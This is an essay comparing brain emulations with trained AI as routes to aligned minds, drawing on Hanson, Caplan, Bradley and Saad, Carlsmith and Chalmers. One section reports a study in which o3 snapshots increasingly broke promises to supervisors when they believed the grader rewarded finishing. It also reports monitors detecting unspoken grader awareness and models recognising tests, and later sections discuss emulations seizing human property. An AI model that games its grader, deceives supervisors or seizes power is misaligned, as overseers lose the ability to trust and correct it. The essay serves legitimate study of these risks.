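An emulation's makers continue to shape her values after the scan, sometimes without realising it, when they set the strength of a simulated hormone or decide what work she does and whom she meets. The effects of a mistake may take months to show.

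### From human text to a trained model

A language model gets its first tendencies from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of human writing. Engineers choose the sources, but nobody could read all of the text, which includes sermons, letters of condolence, advice on fraud and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. The network learns to continue any of these, so at this stage it can imitate many characters but has little character of its own.

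Developers narrow the repertoire with smaller, carefully chosen collections of text and with examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Training can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. If two tactics both earn full marks and the model tries one of them ten times as often, training reinforces that one ten times as often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which are one reason to study a model's character just before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

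*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities a model already has. The study tracked models' internal features during training and found small, gradual changes, mostly in features that deal with formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80 per cent of the improvement from training. The study examined ability, not values, but if the same holds for values, a model's character comes mostly from human writing, and later training selects among traits the model already has.

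Anthropic also sets out in *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Askell wrote most of the document, with help from colleagues and several Claude models. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, it mostly gives principles instead of rigid rules, but absolutely forbids a few things, such as helping to make bioweapons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce practice material and rank the model's responses.

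A few employees can therefore describe, in ordinary English, the character they want for a system that millions of people will talk to. But the system may not end up with that character. It could learn to give the answers the document favours without caring about the reasons behind them, and its developers might notice only in a situation where those reasons supported a different answer.

### The case for starting with a person

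Nobody has written down what people care about in enough detail for a machine to act on it. A mother wants her son to be safe and free, and she settles conflicts between the two case by case. An accurate emulation of her would settle them roughly as she would, even in situations she had never thought about.

People also know a lot about how people go wrong. Loneliness, flattery, fear and exhaustion affect most of us in familiar ways, so an emulation's makers would know what signs of trouble to look for and how to look after it. The developers of an engineered AI may have no idea what would affect it the way a week without sleep affects a person.

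The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats emulation as proof that a more capable mind can share the aims of a less capable one. Its author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and would protect that person even if it took over the world. The author accepts that torture could break this bond, that years of forced, unpaid work might also break it, and that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane.

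This is less reassuring than it seems, because the original person would not survive the scan, so the emulation's concern would have to extend to her family, colleagues and strangers. Most people care about strangers to some extent, but how much varies a great deal.

### The case for a mind built to order

In 2012, when few people worked on AI safety, some of them preferred engineered AI to emulations because they hoped that designers could write down its goal explicitly and keep the rest of the program clear enough to check. Such a program might give every possible outcome o a value U(o), and estimate the probability P(o|a) that each outcome would follow from an action a. It would then choose the action with the highest total, over all outcomes, of

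P(o|a) × U(o)

Anyone could learn the program's goals by reading U. Its designers might even prove that it would keep U when it rewrote its own code. An emulation's goals could not be checked in this way, because no part of a brain lists what its owner wants.

The plan assumed that somebody could write a good U, which emulation doesn't require. If U left out something people value, the program would sacrifice it whenever that raised the total. Engineers went on to build trained networks instead, which have no U. A network's aims, if it has any, are spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote, much as a person's are spread over her synapses. Claude's published constitution describes the values Anthropic hopes the model has, whereas U would have been what the program actually pursued.

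*Giving AIs safe motivations* describes three ways to make AI more transparent. Developers could combine opaque components into agents that people can understand, learn to interpret the neural networks themselves, or abandon such networks for a new kind of AI. The ideal of 2012 is still a long way off, since one of these options is to start again.

The remaining case for engineered AI is more practical. Developers can test a model thousands of times before releasing it, retrain it, and discard versions that behave badly. They could do much of this with an emulation, but the hardware would be far more expensive, and each discarded version might be a person. Engineered AI also has no ancestors who fought rivals or climbed hierarchies, so it needn't inherit their cruelty or ambition. It might still learn both from human writing, or become ambitious because ambition helps it earn high scores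 in training.

Researchers can also look inside a trained network. In principle the makers of an emulation could do the same, since the software would hold the state of every simulated neuron. But neuroscientists had complete access to the Atari chip and still didn't learn how it worked. Trained networks are easier to study mainly because researchers already have plenty of them and can alter them and repeat experiments as often as they like.

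### What reinforcement learning taught o3

Training can reward the right behaviour and still teach the wrong aim. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for one wrong aim, reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the grader seems to reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model with this aim and a model with the intended aim behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

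The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model to hold different beliefs about the grader, each on a large set of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

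They used two snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, both from a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier snapshot and by about 68 in the late one.

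The researchers set the grader's wishes against the leadership's because, in earlier trials that described only one party's wishes, the models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same. To check the improved method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

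They also tested choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that o3 was simply getting better at following any preference it had read about. Teaching gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader, raising the average shift in its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

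The snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tests involved coding, where the researchers expected reward-seeking to be strongest, so the same model might pay little attention to graders in ordinary conversation. Some models also recognised the situation as a test and sided with the user because they thought the graders wanted that. Within these limits, the result is strong evidence that training for ability alone can make a model care more about its grader than about its developers' wishes.

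*Physics of RL* suggests why this might get worse. A habit that suits one kind of task is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader wants can be rewarded on any task. In the essay's toy mathematical model, sufficiently varied training makes this reward-seeking dominate even if the AI seldom reasons that way at first. Real training may behave differently.

Researchers have also found signs of reward-seeking inside networks. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers pushed against the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. These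 findings are worrying, but they also support the practical case for engineered AI, because researchers can look for reward-seeking inside a network, which an employer can't do with a job applicant who is trying to please the interviewer.

### How much people differ

An emulation starts out only as good as the person it copies. In an experiment on honesty, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked students to roll a die in private and report the number. Students who reported one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and those who reported a six earned nothing. If everyone had been honest, about 17 per cent would have reported a six, but only about 6 per cent did. This suggests that about 39 per cent of the students would have told the truth whatever they rolled. About a fifth seem to have lied to get the highest payment.

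In Stanley Milgram's most famous experiment on obedience, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were actually fake. Twenty-six continued to the top of the scale, and 14 refused at some point. Many who continued were visibly upset, and some may have doubted that the shocks were real, so the experiment is evidence about obedience at least as much as cruelty.

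Economists study a small kind of unchecked power with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with a stranger who can't respond. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, players gave away about 28 per cent of the money, but 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent shared it equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

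These figures show that ordinary people in the same room, under the same rules, behave very differently from one another even when little is at stake. Real power might widen these differences, as it may have done between Washington and Robespierre, or it might make everyone behave worse. The figures can't be compared with o3's broken promises, because the tasks and stakes were too different.

The chance of copying a psychopath rises with the number of people the makers copy. Perhaps one person in a hundred meets the usual criteria for psychopathy. If so, a group of ten founders picked at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one psychopath, and a group of a hundred about a 63 per cent chance. Careful screening would reduce the risk, but some psychopaths are charming and might pass, and screeners cannot observe how a candidate would act with power over a whole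 society.

In the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations*, a reader of the 2025 essay objected that a perfect copy of a cruel or fanatical person would be as dangerous as any rogue AI. The reader imagined a believer who would lovingly rebuild Hell and condemn people to it. Another commenter feared that owners would keep emulations on private servers and abuse them undetected, and that governments would stop defending people who could not rebel.

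The essay's author replied that developers should emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest, as happens now. This works only while power stays fairly evenly spread. If the worst of a hundred emulated people were also the most willing to make copies, competition could lead to that person's copies making up most of the population.

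All copies of one version of a trained model have the same network and therefore the same flaws, but developers can test that version a million times before releasing it. The makers of a clan of emulations copied from one person would have the same advantage. But if a thousand people founded the successful clans, as Hanson expects, each founder's emulation would need separate testing.

### Learning a person by imitation

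*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a program that would learn to be one particular person by studying her. This approach falls between scanning a person and training an AI on everyone's writing.

The author suspects that any AI that fully shared a person's aims would have to contain something like an emulation of that person. Suppose an assistant serves a woman by predicting what she would want. A rough model of her is enough to order her groceries. To decide how she would want a new planet settled, the assistant needs a model that captures much more of how she thinks, until it is in effect emulating her. The author thinks there is a decent chance that, for nearly everyone, a perfectly aligned successor would have to contain such an emulation.

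The proposed method is imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what the woman will do next. The essay discusses a danger raised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. At lunch, the woman only has to choose tea or coffee, but to score well, the network has to estimate the probability that she will choose tea (say, 0.7) and how it changes if she has slept badly. Predicting her could therefore take more intelligence than being her. The network might become like an alien actress who plays the woman perfectly but has goals of her own.

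The proposed solution is to make prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the woman's brain. If the recordings almost determine her next action, predicting her is hardly more difficult than simulating her. But a recording from just before she speaks may already contain her decision, which the network could simply read off. The recordings would therefore get older as training progressed, perhaps by a second and then by a minute, so that the network had to reproduce more of her thinking itself. The network would also start untrained instead of building on a large language model, so that a failed attempt would probably not begin much cleverer than a person.

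The biggest obstacle, according to the author, is that the woman responds to the world around her. If she stands up because her phone rings, a network that predicts her also has to predict her callers. To stop the network from learning about everything else, researchers would have to record her in a very carefully controlled environment. The method would also produce less capable AI than ordinary training does with the same computing power, so it might require a pause in more dangerous kinds of AI development. In addition, researchers can currently record only tiny volumes of the human brain in the necessary detail.

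In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why a successor should have to be an emulation. People's feelings, drives and moral intuitions often conflict. If there are facts about the right way to turn them into consistent preferences, a different kind of AI might discover those facts, while an emulation might not be a good enough philosopher to find them, or might not care to. If there are no such facts, a person can only keep thinking until she makes up her mind, and running her mind may be unavoidable. Emulation could be the only way to carry out her values or a poor one, depending on whether such facts exist, and Dai doubted that anyone would settle that question in time.

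The author agreed that there are probably no such facts, but denied that the plan depends on this. The author replied that some emulations might work out what they ought to want, and the rest would have time to build an AI that could. This is a reasonable answer if the emulations are patient and nobody is racing them to build one.

Dai also pointed out that machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training data, and said he had heard of little progress on this. The author replied that these systems are improving quickly, and hoped to arrange for an imitator's abilities to fail along with its values. Such an imitator would be much safer than one that stayed competent after it stopped sharing the woman's values, but the essay doesn't show how to guarantee this.

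Dai worried that even a perfect imitator might have the resources of whole stars and use them for something terrible. He thought it would help to choose the first people to emulate for their skill at philosophy, but they would not represent humanity. The group would probably include far too many atheists, for example, and many people would oppose the plan. He also asked why the first group, once in power, would bother to emulate anyone else. The author admitted there was no guarantee that they would.

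### Whether the makers may correct a mind

Retraining a network or editing an emulation is acceptable only if the makers are entitled to change the mind they have made. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if the mind matters morally, shaping its values may seriously wrong it. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company assembles from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't a copy of anyone, and at first she can't think coherently. Engineers adjust her until she can, then test her values and remove the ones they dislike.

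Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma might suffer, several of which come directly from this testing. The company makes her believe she has escaped, to find out how she would behave if she did. When she begins to think that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. It monitors her thoughts without her knowledge, destroys copies of her, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her loyalty survives. It also wrongs her by creating her for its own purposes, confining her, limiting her abilities, using her labour without fair pay or free consent, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

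The company might try to make Emma want all this. Other philosophers have imagined a conscious space probe designed to love its mission of plunging into the Sun. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could give Emma such wishes at the start, because her values emerge only through long training. She can't consent in advance to the process that will produce her consent, and she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. If she also ought to be free to reflect on her values, she might later reject her mission.

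Giving her a pleasant life in return doesn't solve the problem, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch them. Bradley and Saad are also sceptical of the excuse that a less scrupulous company would otherwise build such systems first, since every company could say so, and the race would speed up if they all did. They want to delay these systems until somebody can show how to align them ethically, which they don't claim is impossible.

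Their argument allows for doubt about whether Emma is conscious. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1 per cent. In their story, one stage of her correction takes about ten million years of her own time. Even at 1 per cent, that is equivalent in expectation to treating a human this way for 100,000 years. But at $40,000 an hour, those ten million years would cost about $3.5 quadrillion, roughly thirty times the world's annual output, so mistreatment on this scale would require much cheaper hardware.

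A faithful copy of a willing adult would avoid some of these wrongs. She could agree before the scan to a fixed period of tests, knowing what they involved, and she would wake up with values the company hadn't made. But because those values are her own, correcting her is also harder to defend. If the company edits her politics because it dislikes them, it overrides convictions she formed over a lifetime. That is much closer to ordinary brainwashing than anything it does to Emma in her first, incoherent stage.

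Bradley and Saad's example of a trained system is Antony, an imaginary AI of 2030 with human-level abilities and several features that scientists associate with consciousness. His interests are less certain to matter than Emma's. But if he can suffer, he may suffer in ways that nobody recognises, which Bradley and Saad call "alien harms". The less a mind resembles ours, the less likely it is to matter morally and to suffer familiar wrongs, but the more likely it is to suffer wrongs that we can't detect.

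If a trained system develops interests only late in its training, any changes its developers make before then wrong no one. But nobody knows how to identify that moment, and because trained AI is much cheaper to run than an emulation, a mistake could affect far more minds. Among other measures, Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that rises with the evidence that a system matters morally and with how badly its users would be treating it if it did.

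| | Emulation | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of values | One person's genes and life, then the engineers' settings | Human writing, graded tasks and written principles |
| Spread | As wide as among the people copied | Copies of one version share the same flaws, but may act differently depending on what they think a grader wants |
| Inspectability | Every simulated neuron is readable, but hard to interpret | Every number is readable, and researchers can already detect some unspoken motives |
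| Ease of correction | Hard, because one edit may alter many traits | Easier, but more training may teach the model to please its grader |
| Moral cost of correction | High, because it overrides a person's own convictions | Uncertain, and harder to recognise if the system can suffer |

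## Whether emulations would count as our descendants

Most people accept that their children will outlive them and hold some opinions their parents would dislike. Hanson thinks we should see emulations, and AI in general, in much the same way, as a new generation that will inherit the world and change it. He argued this in a short 2012 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

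### Machines without a slot for goals

In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines far more intelligent than humans might destroy humanity and what it values as a side effect of pursuing something else. Someone would have to give the machines good goals before they became too powerful to control. But Muehlhauser and Salamon added that some machines may have no clear "slot" for goals, meaning a place in the program where an engineer could specify them.

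Hanson objected that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of cell-by-cell emulations of human brains. The online post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints his full reply. One commenter there thinks Hanson misunderstood their chapter, and that it was about AI loosely inspired by the brain rather than copies of human brains.

Hanson correctly read the sentence about the slot for goals as applying to emulations. It begins "WBEs and other brain-inspired AIs", and WBE is the chapter's abbreviation for whole brain emulation. But Muehlhauser and Salamon don't treat emulations as especially bad. They say that other opaque designs, and even transparent ones, may also lack such a slot, and they doubt that anyone would know what to write in it if there were one.

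A mind can also have good goals without having a slot for them. A faithful emulation starts with the goals of the person it copies, so the missing slot matters only to someone who wants to change those goals, or to keep them fixed while engineers alter the rest of the mind. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that greater intelligence makes a mind better at pursuing its original goals without changing them, but concede that this may be less true of early emulations. The reader who corrected Hanson also wrote that emulations have no "value loading problem", meaning that nobody has to work out how to put human values into them. That is right when an emulation starts running, but its values may change over centuries of experience or dozens of edits.

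### The argument about generations

Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon has four steps:

1. Humanity's power over the world has grown, and the growth has sped up in a few big jumps, such as those from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.
2. People's values also change, and they change faster when power grows faster.
3. If growth speeds up again, a single lifetime will contain more of both kinds of change, so older people will live alongside younger ones who are stronger and want different things.
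4. For the older people, it makes little difference whether the younger ones are "machines or biological meat".

He concludes that Muehlhauser and Salamon have described an ancient problem, because their warning still makes sense when he replaces "AI" and "machines" with "descendants". He says parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

Hanson returned to the argument in 2023, when chatbots had made many people afraid of AI. He expected economic and technical change to speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century, so that even without AI, people would soon have values we would find alien. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he went further and called AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as anything that shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and thinks most of these have been cultural for the past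 ten thousand years. Developers now train AI to value laughter, friendship, law and liberty, so in his view AI carries our genes. He thinks fighting it would be an evolutionary mistake, like forbidding people to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

Counting culture as genes stretches the word "descendant" a long way. By that standard, a foreign army that learned our songs would be partly descended from us. Descent would then depend on how much of us a mind carries, and people who fear AI think it may carry too little. Emulations qualify more easily than engineered AI, because an emulated brain keeps what a person's DNA built as well as what she learned. The appeal to evolution is weak in either case, because people who use contraception also defy natural selection, and few of them think they are making a mistake.

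### How much human values have changed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tells readers to expect their descendants to differ from them as much as they themselves differ from their ancestors. Caplan, writing at Econlib, thinks this difference is small. He sees a largely constant human nature, and says that Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome make more sense to him than their modern equivalents.

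Old books are a biased sample, because people stop reading the ones that no longer make sense to them. Readers can also understand someone's motives without sharing their values. A modern reader can understand a Roman's ambition, jealousy and grief, and still be shocked that he watched prisoners being killed for entertainment.

Some changes that look like changes of values may be changes of opinion. In *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson imagines parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight for their country or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He says they should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they adopted in support of something else. In a dialogue in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a participant called Katja makes a similar distinction, saying she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods but would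 mind no longer caring whether she had food she liked.

Hanson thinks growing wealth is drawing people back towards foragers' values. If he is right, values can move back when circumstances do, which is less alarming than endless drift. But emulations would live in circumstances nobody has lived in before, so they may have no earlier values to return to.

### Whether faster growth means faster change

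The link between growth and values is the least tested part of the argument. By Hanson's figures, the farming economy doubled about every thousand years, and the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the past century. The 4,700 years he assigns to farming therefore contain about five doublings, and the past hundred years contain nearly seven. If each doubling changed values by the same amount, values would have changed more in the past century than between the building of the pyramids and the year 1700. That may be true of values about family size and the position of women, but it is hard to believe of values in general, since the earlier period includes the beginnings of Buddhism, Christianity and Islam.

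Countries that grew at different speeds don't fit a simple rule either. South Korea's economy has doubled more than five times since 1960, while Britain's has doubled about twice. South Koreans live very differently from their grandparents, but some of the changes, such as smaller families, had already happened in richer countries. Growth probably changes what people want, but not by a fixed amount per doubling and not always in a new direction.

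Even if Hanson is right about the link, the conflict between generations would mostly be between emulations and humans. He expects the emulation economy to double every month. If emulations think a thousand times faster than humans, each doubling would take about 83 years of their own time, so an emulation would see less growth in a lifetime than people do now. A retired human would see twelve doublings in a calendar year, which would take 180 years at the current pace.

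Hanson had made the same argument against Chalmers's work on superintelligent AI, suggesting that older generations could use ordinary contracts to pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers raised a related objection, that humans might have nothing valuable enough to offer a superintelligent machine, and that such a machine would have little reason to obey human law. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson replies that people living many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, but conflict stayed manageable because each generation was about as powerful as the next. He asks readers to imagine that industry had never sped up growth, but that people could preserve their brains in plastic and wake a thousand generations later. He argues that a few such sleepers wouldn't suddenly make it vital to control everyone's values.

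This is a good answer about emulations dealing with slightly newer emulations. It is less convincing about humans, who would soon be many generations behind. A few sleepers would own little that anyone wanted, whereas Hanson's humans begin the era owning almost everything. At Econlib, Caplan puts a number on the danger. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, he says, the chance in each calendar year would be around 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass. That requires about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, and the chance would be

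1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18 per cent

a year, or about 87 per cent over a decade.

Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth, and that he could say little about what happened after the year or two his book covers. Caplan asked whether the arithmetic was wrong. The arithmetic is weak because it gives every generation the same chance, whatever earlier ones did. A property right that forty generations have respected may be harder to overturn than a new one. But the humans' share would also look stranger to each new generation, which would be further removed from the people who had agreed to it.

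### An emulation compared with a child

An emulation would resemble the person it came from much more closely than a child resembles a parent. A child gets half of each parent's genes, grows up among different people and may reject everything the parents believe, whereas an emulation begins with the convictions that person held as an adult. This is a strong point in favour of emulations for people who worry that the next generation will want different things.

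Children, however, are weaker than their parents and depend on them for years, and parents and children usually become attached during that time. An emulation would be at full strength from its first day. But it would still remember being a child with human parents, and so would every copy made from it.

Emulations would also be descended from very few people. Almost anyone can have children, but Hanson expects about a thousand copy clans, each made up of copies of one person, to earn most of the wages. That is one founder for every eight million people in a world of eight billion. The emulations would be everyone else's heirs only in speaking their language and knowing their history. Caplan says that he and nearly everyone else use "descendants" to mean biological humans. Many people might accept an emulation of their own mother as family but feel no kinship with a billion copies of a stranger.

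Critics of Hanson's argument mostly have engineered AI in mind. The post that reprints his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon points out that we could also call a computer virus or the design of a nuclear weapon our child, and that this wouldn't tell us how to treat it. We would first have to show that it resembles a child in the ways that matter. Another reader there used the slogan "You have no idea how BIG mindspace is". Human generations have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies they may kill, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware, which an AI might want to do.

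The essay *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* accepts that Hanson's argument would apply to an AI that learned by the same rules as a brain and grew up in a robot body as a child does, because such an AI would probably turn out like a person. Current AI training is nothing like that, but a digital human would avoid much of the problem. So the comparison with children suits emulations far better than trained AI systems, to which Hanson now mostly applies it.

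One argument against trained AI also counts against emulations. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases part of their case as the claim that knowing a mind was produced by evolution or training is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. Evolution produced human brains too, so if the argument is sound, there is some reason to doubt that we can predict what emulations would want in a world of copies, spurs and adjustable hunger. Emulations would have one advantage, since people have already lived in many settings that evolution never prepared them for, such as cities and monasteries.

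### Controlling the values of people who don't exist yet

Hanson directs his sharpest criticism at Muehlhauser and Salamon's proposal to work out how to build an AI with stable, desirable goals before anyone builds one that can improve itself. He calls this "value totalitarianism". Just as political totalitarians control institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change, he argues, value totalitarians would do so to prevent unwanted changes in values, and they would give up growth until they were sure of total control. He thinks the plan would work only if AI with a transparent design came early and ran efficiently, and if either every team agreed on good values or the first team to succeed stopped all the others. He doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require. He says we teach children our values but are revolted when someone raises a child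 who can no longer question them. He still admits that the approach belongs among the options.

The chapter gives him some grounds for this. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest that an AI with good goals and enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one, and whoever controlled such an AI would have enormous power. The charge that they would sacrifice growth is less fair, since they also expect such an AI to make great discoveries much sooner than people would.

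"Brainwashing" is also a misleading word for choosing which minds to create. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that current AI training raises much more serious concerns, because developers alter a system that already exists. Emulation would involve both kinds of control. Choosing one volunteer over another for scanning is like diverting the boulder, while editing the emulation's convictions afterwards alters someone who already exists.

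Carlsmith mainly discusses Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI are "othering" it, fearing it because it is different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson argues that these people fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson believes neither is true, and concludes that the extra fear must be prejudice in favour of their own group.

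Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain power, it is reasonable to keep your children away from him. Hanson expects companies to train AI to fit into a human economy, but Carlsmith thinks he is too quick to conclude from this that AI will have something like human values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans once AI held most of the physical power.

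The doubt about law applies fully to emulations, though the doubt about values applies much less. A commenter on the essay defends Hanson on different grounds, pointing out that AIs may not unite against humanity. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they have never seen themselves as a team. Rival emulation clans might likewise have more to fear from each other than from humans. This rivalry would protect humans less if a few clans became superorganisms, because each side in a conflict could then be very large and loyal.

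Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that human values will drift far from ours even without AI. Hanson treats this drift as a reason to worry less about AI. Carlsmith argues that if the drift led our descendants to make a world we would find worthless even after long reflection, anyone who cares whether the future is good should conclude that human values need more guidance as well.

Hanson asks, aren't we glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them? Carlsmith calls this a poor test, because almost any beings are glad that nobody replaced them with different ones. If we accidentally created a civilisation that loved suffering, its members would be glad too. Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks would be glad that our values had changed, once they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have changed his mind, preventing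 abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. Hanson can't easily use this argument, because he thinks competition and circumstance have changed values far more than reasoning has.

Carlsmith remains uneasy about controlling what future people want, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. Carlsmith's version of the test was never possible with Aristotle, but it would be with emulations. A clan could wake a saved copy of its founder and ask whether she approved of what her successors had come to believe.

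### A future worth 4.9 out of 10

Muehlhauser and Salamon respond in a footnote to the claim that conflict with AI is merely conflict between generations. They write that earlier conflicts destroyed particular peoples, but this one could end the whole human species. With emulations, it is debatable whether that would count as an ending, because the last biological human might die in a world full of minds that remembered human childhoods.

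Caplan pressed Hanson on this question. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson scored three futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best). He stressed that the scores reflected his personal values and had no bearing on the quality of his book.

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the age of emulations, with a decent chance of continuing | 5 |
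| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled. He wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it at all. He thought Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

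Hanson objected that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future is hugely valuable. He is right, but the scores still imply trade-offs that few people would accept. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of reaching the age of emulations, with success scored at 5 and failure at 2, so that the expected score is 3.5. If a policy raised the chance to 52 per cent but guaranteed that all biological humans would die within a year of success, the expected score would be 0.52 × 4.9 + 0.48 × 2, or about 3.51, so anyone who took the scores literally would choose the policy.

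Commenters on Caplan's post raised difficulties for his position. Peter Gerdes asked why replacing brain cells with chips should be horrifying when replacing limbs isn't, as long as the chips do the same job and produce the same experiences. He also doubted that extinction would be permanent, since a civilisation able to scan brains could probably assemble a human genome and bring people back. Another commenter imagined waking up to find that everyone had moved into a computer overnight with their minds unchanged, and asked how terrible that would be on a scale of one to ten.

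Their underlying disagreement is about whether emulations have experiences. Hanson said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think that consciousness and moral value require atoms with eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of the body's weight), a theory he called "bizarrely numerological". Caplan thinks Hanson's neglect of biological humans in *The Age of Em* makes sense only if emulations are conscious. Hanson answered that he wrote little about humans because very little happens to them in that era. Caplan found this bizarre, since on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

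### Whether anyone would be there to inherit

An emulation could be an heir without being the same person as its original, just as children are heirs without being their parents. But an emulation that wasn't conscious would be much harder to regard as an heir. If emulations felt nothing, their civilisation might write symphonies and cure diseases with nobody to enjoy the results, which is the outcome Bostrom feared from unlimited competition.

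Chalmers argues that an accurate emulation would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that replace a man's neurons one at a time. Each device learns how its neuron behaves and then takes over its job, perhaps by exchanging signals with a distant computer, until the computer is running the whole brain. The man behaves normally throughout. Chalmers concludes that he would also stay fully conscious, because the alternatives are very hard to believe. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, at some stage he might be seeing in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever.

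The argument assumes that a clear-headed person couldn't be so wrong about his own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, but their brains no longer work normally and they bump into furniture, whereas the man in Chalmers's story would pass every test of sight. The argument also assumes that each replacement is perfect, so it gives less reason to think that an emulation would be conscious if half its synapses were deleted and its hormones were crudely modeled.

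Whether the emulation would be the same person is a separate question, and Chalmers says he hasn't settled it. If a scanner copied Dave's brain without harming it, the original man would still be Dave and the copy would be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying the original brain would make the copy Dave. Yet if engineers replaced 1 per cent of his brain each month for a hundred months, he wouldn't seem to die in any particular month, and doing it all in a few minutes doesn't obviously change that. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. He trusts gradual replacement most, but today's scanning methods don't work that way.

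If Chalmers's doubts are justified, humanity could have conscious and worthy heirs even though everyone who uploaded in the hope of living longer had died. Those deaths would be a tragedy, and people should hear about this possibility before they agree to upload.

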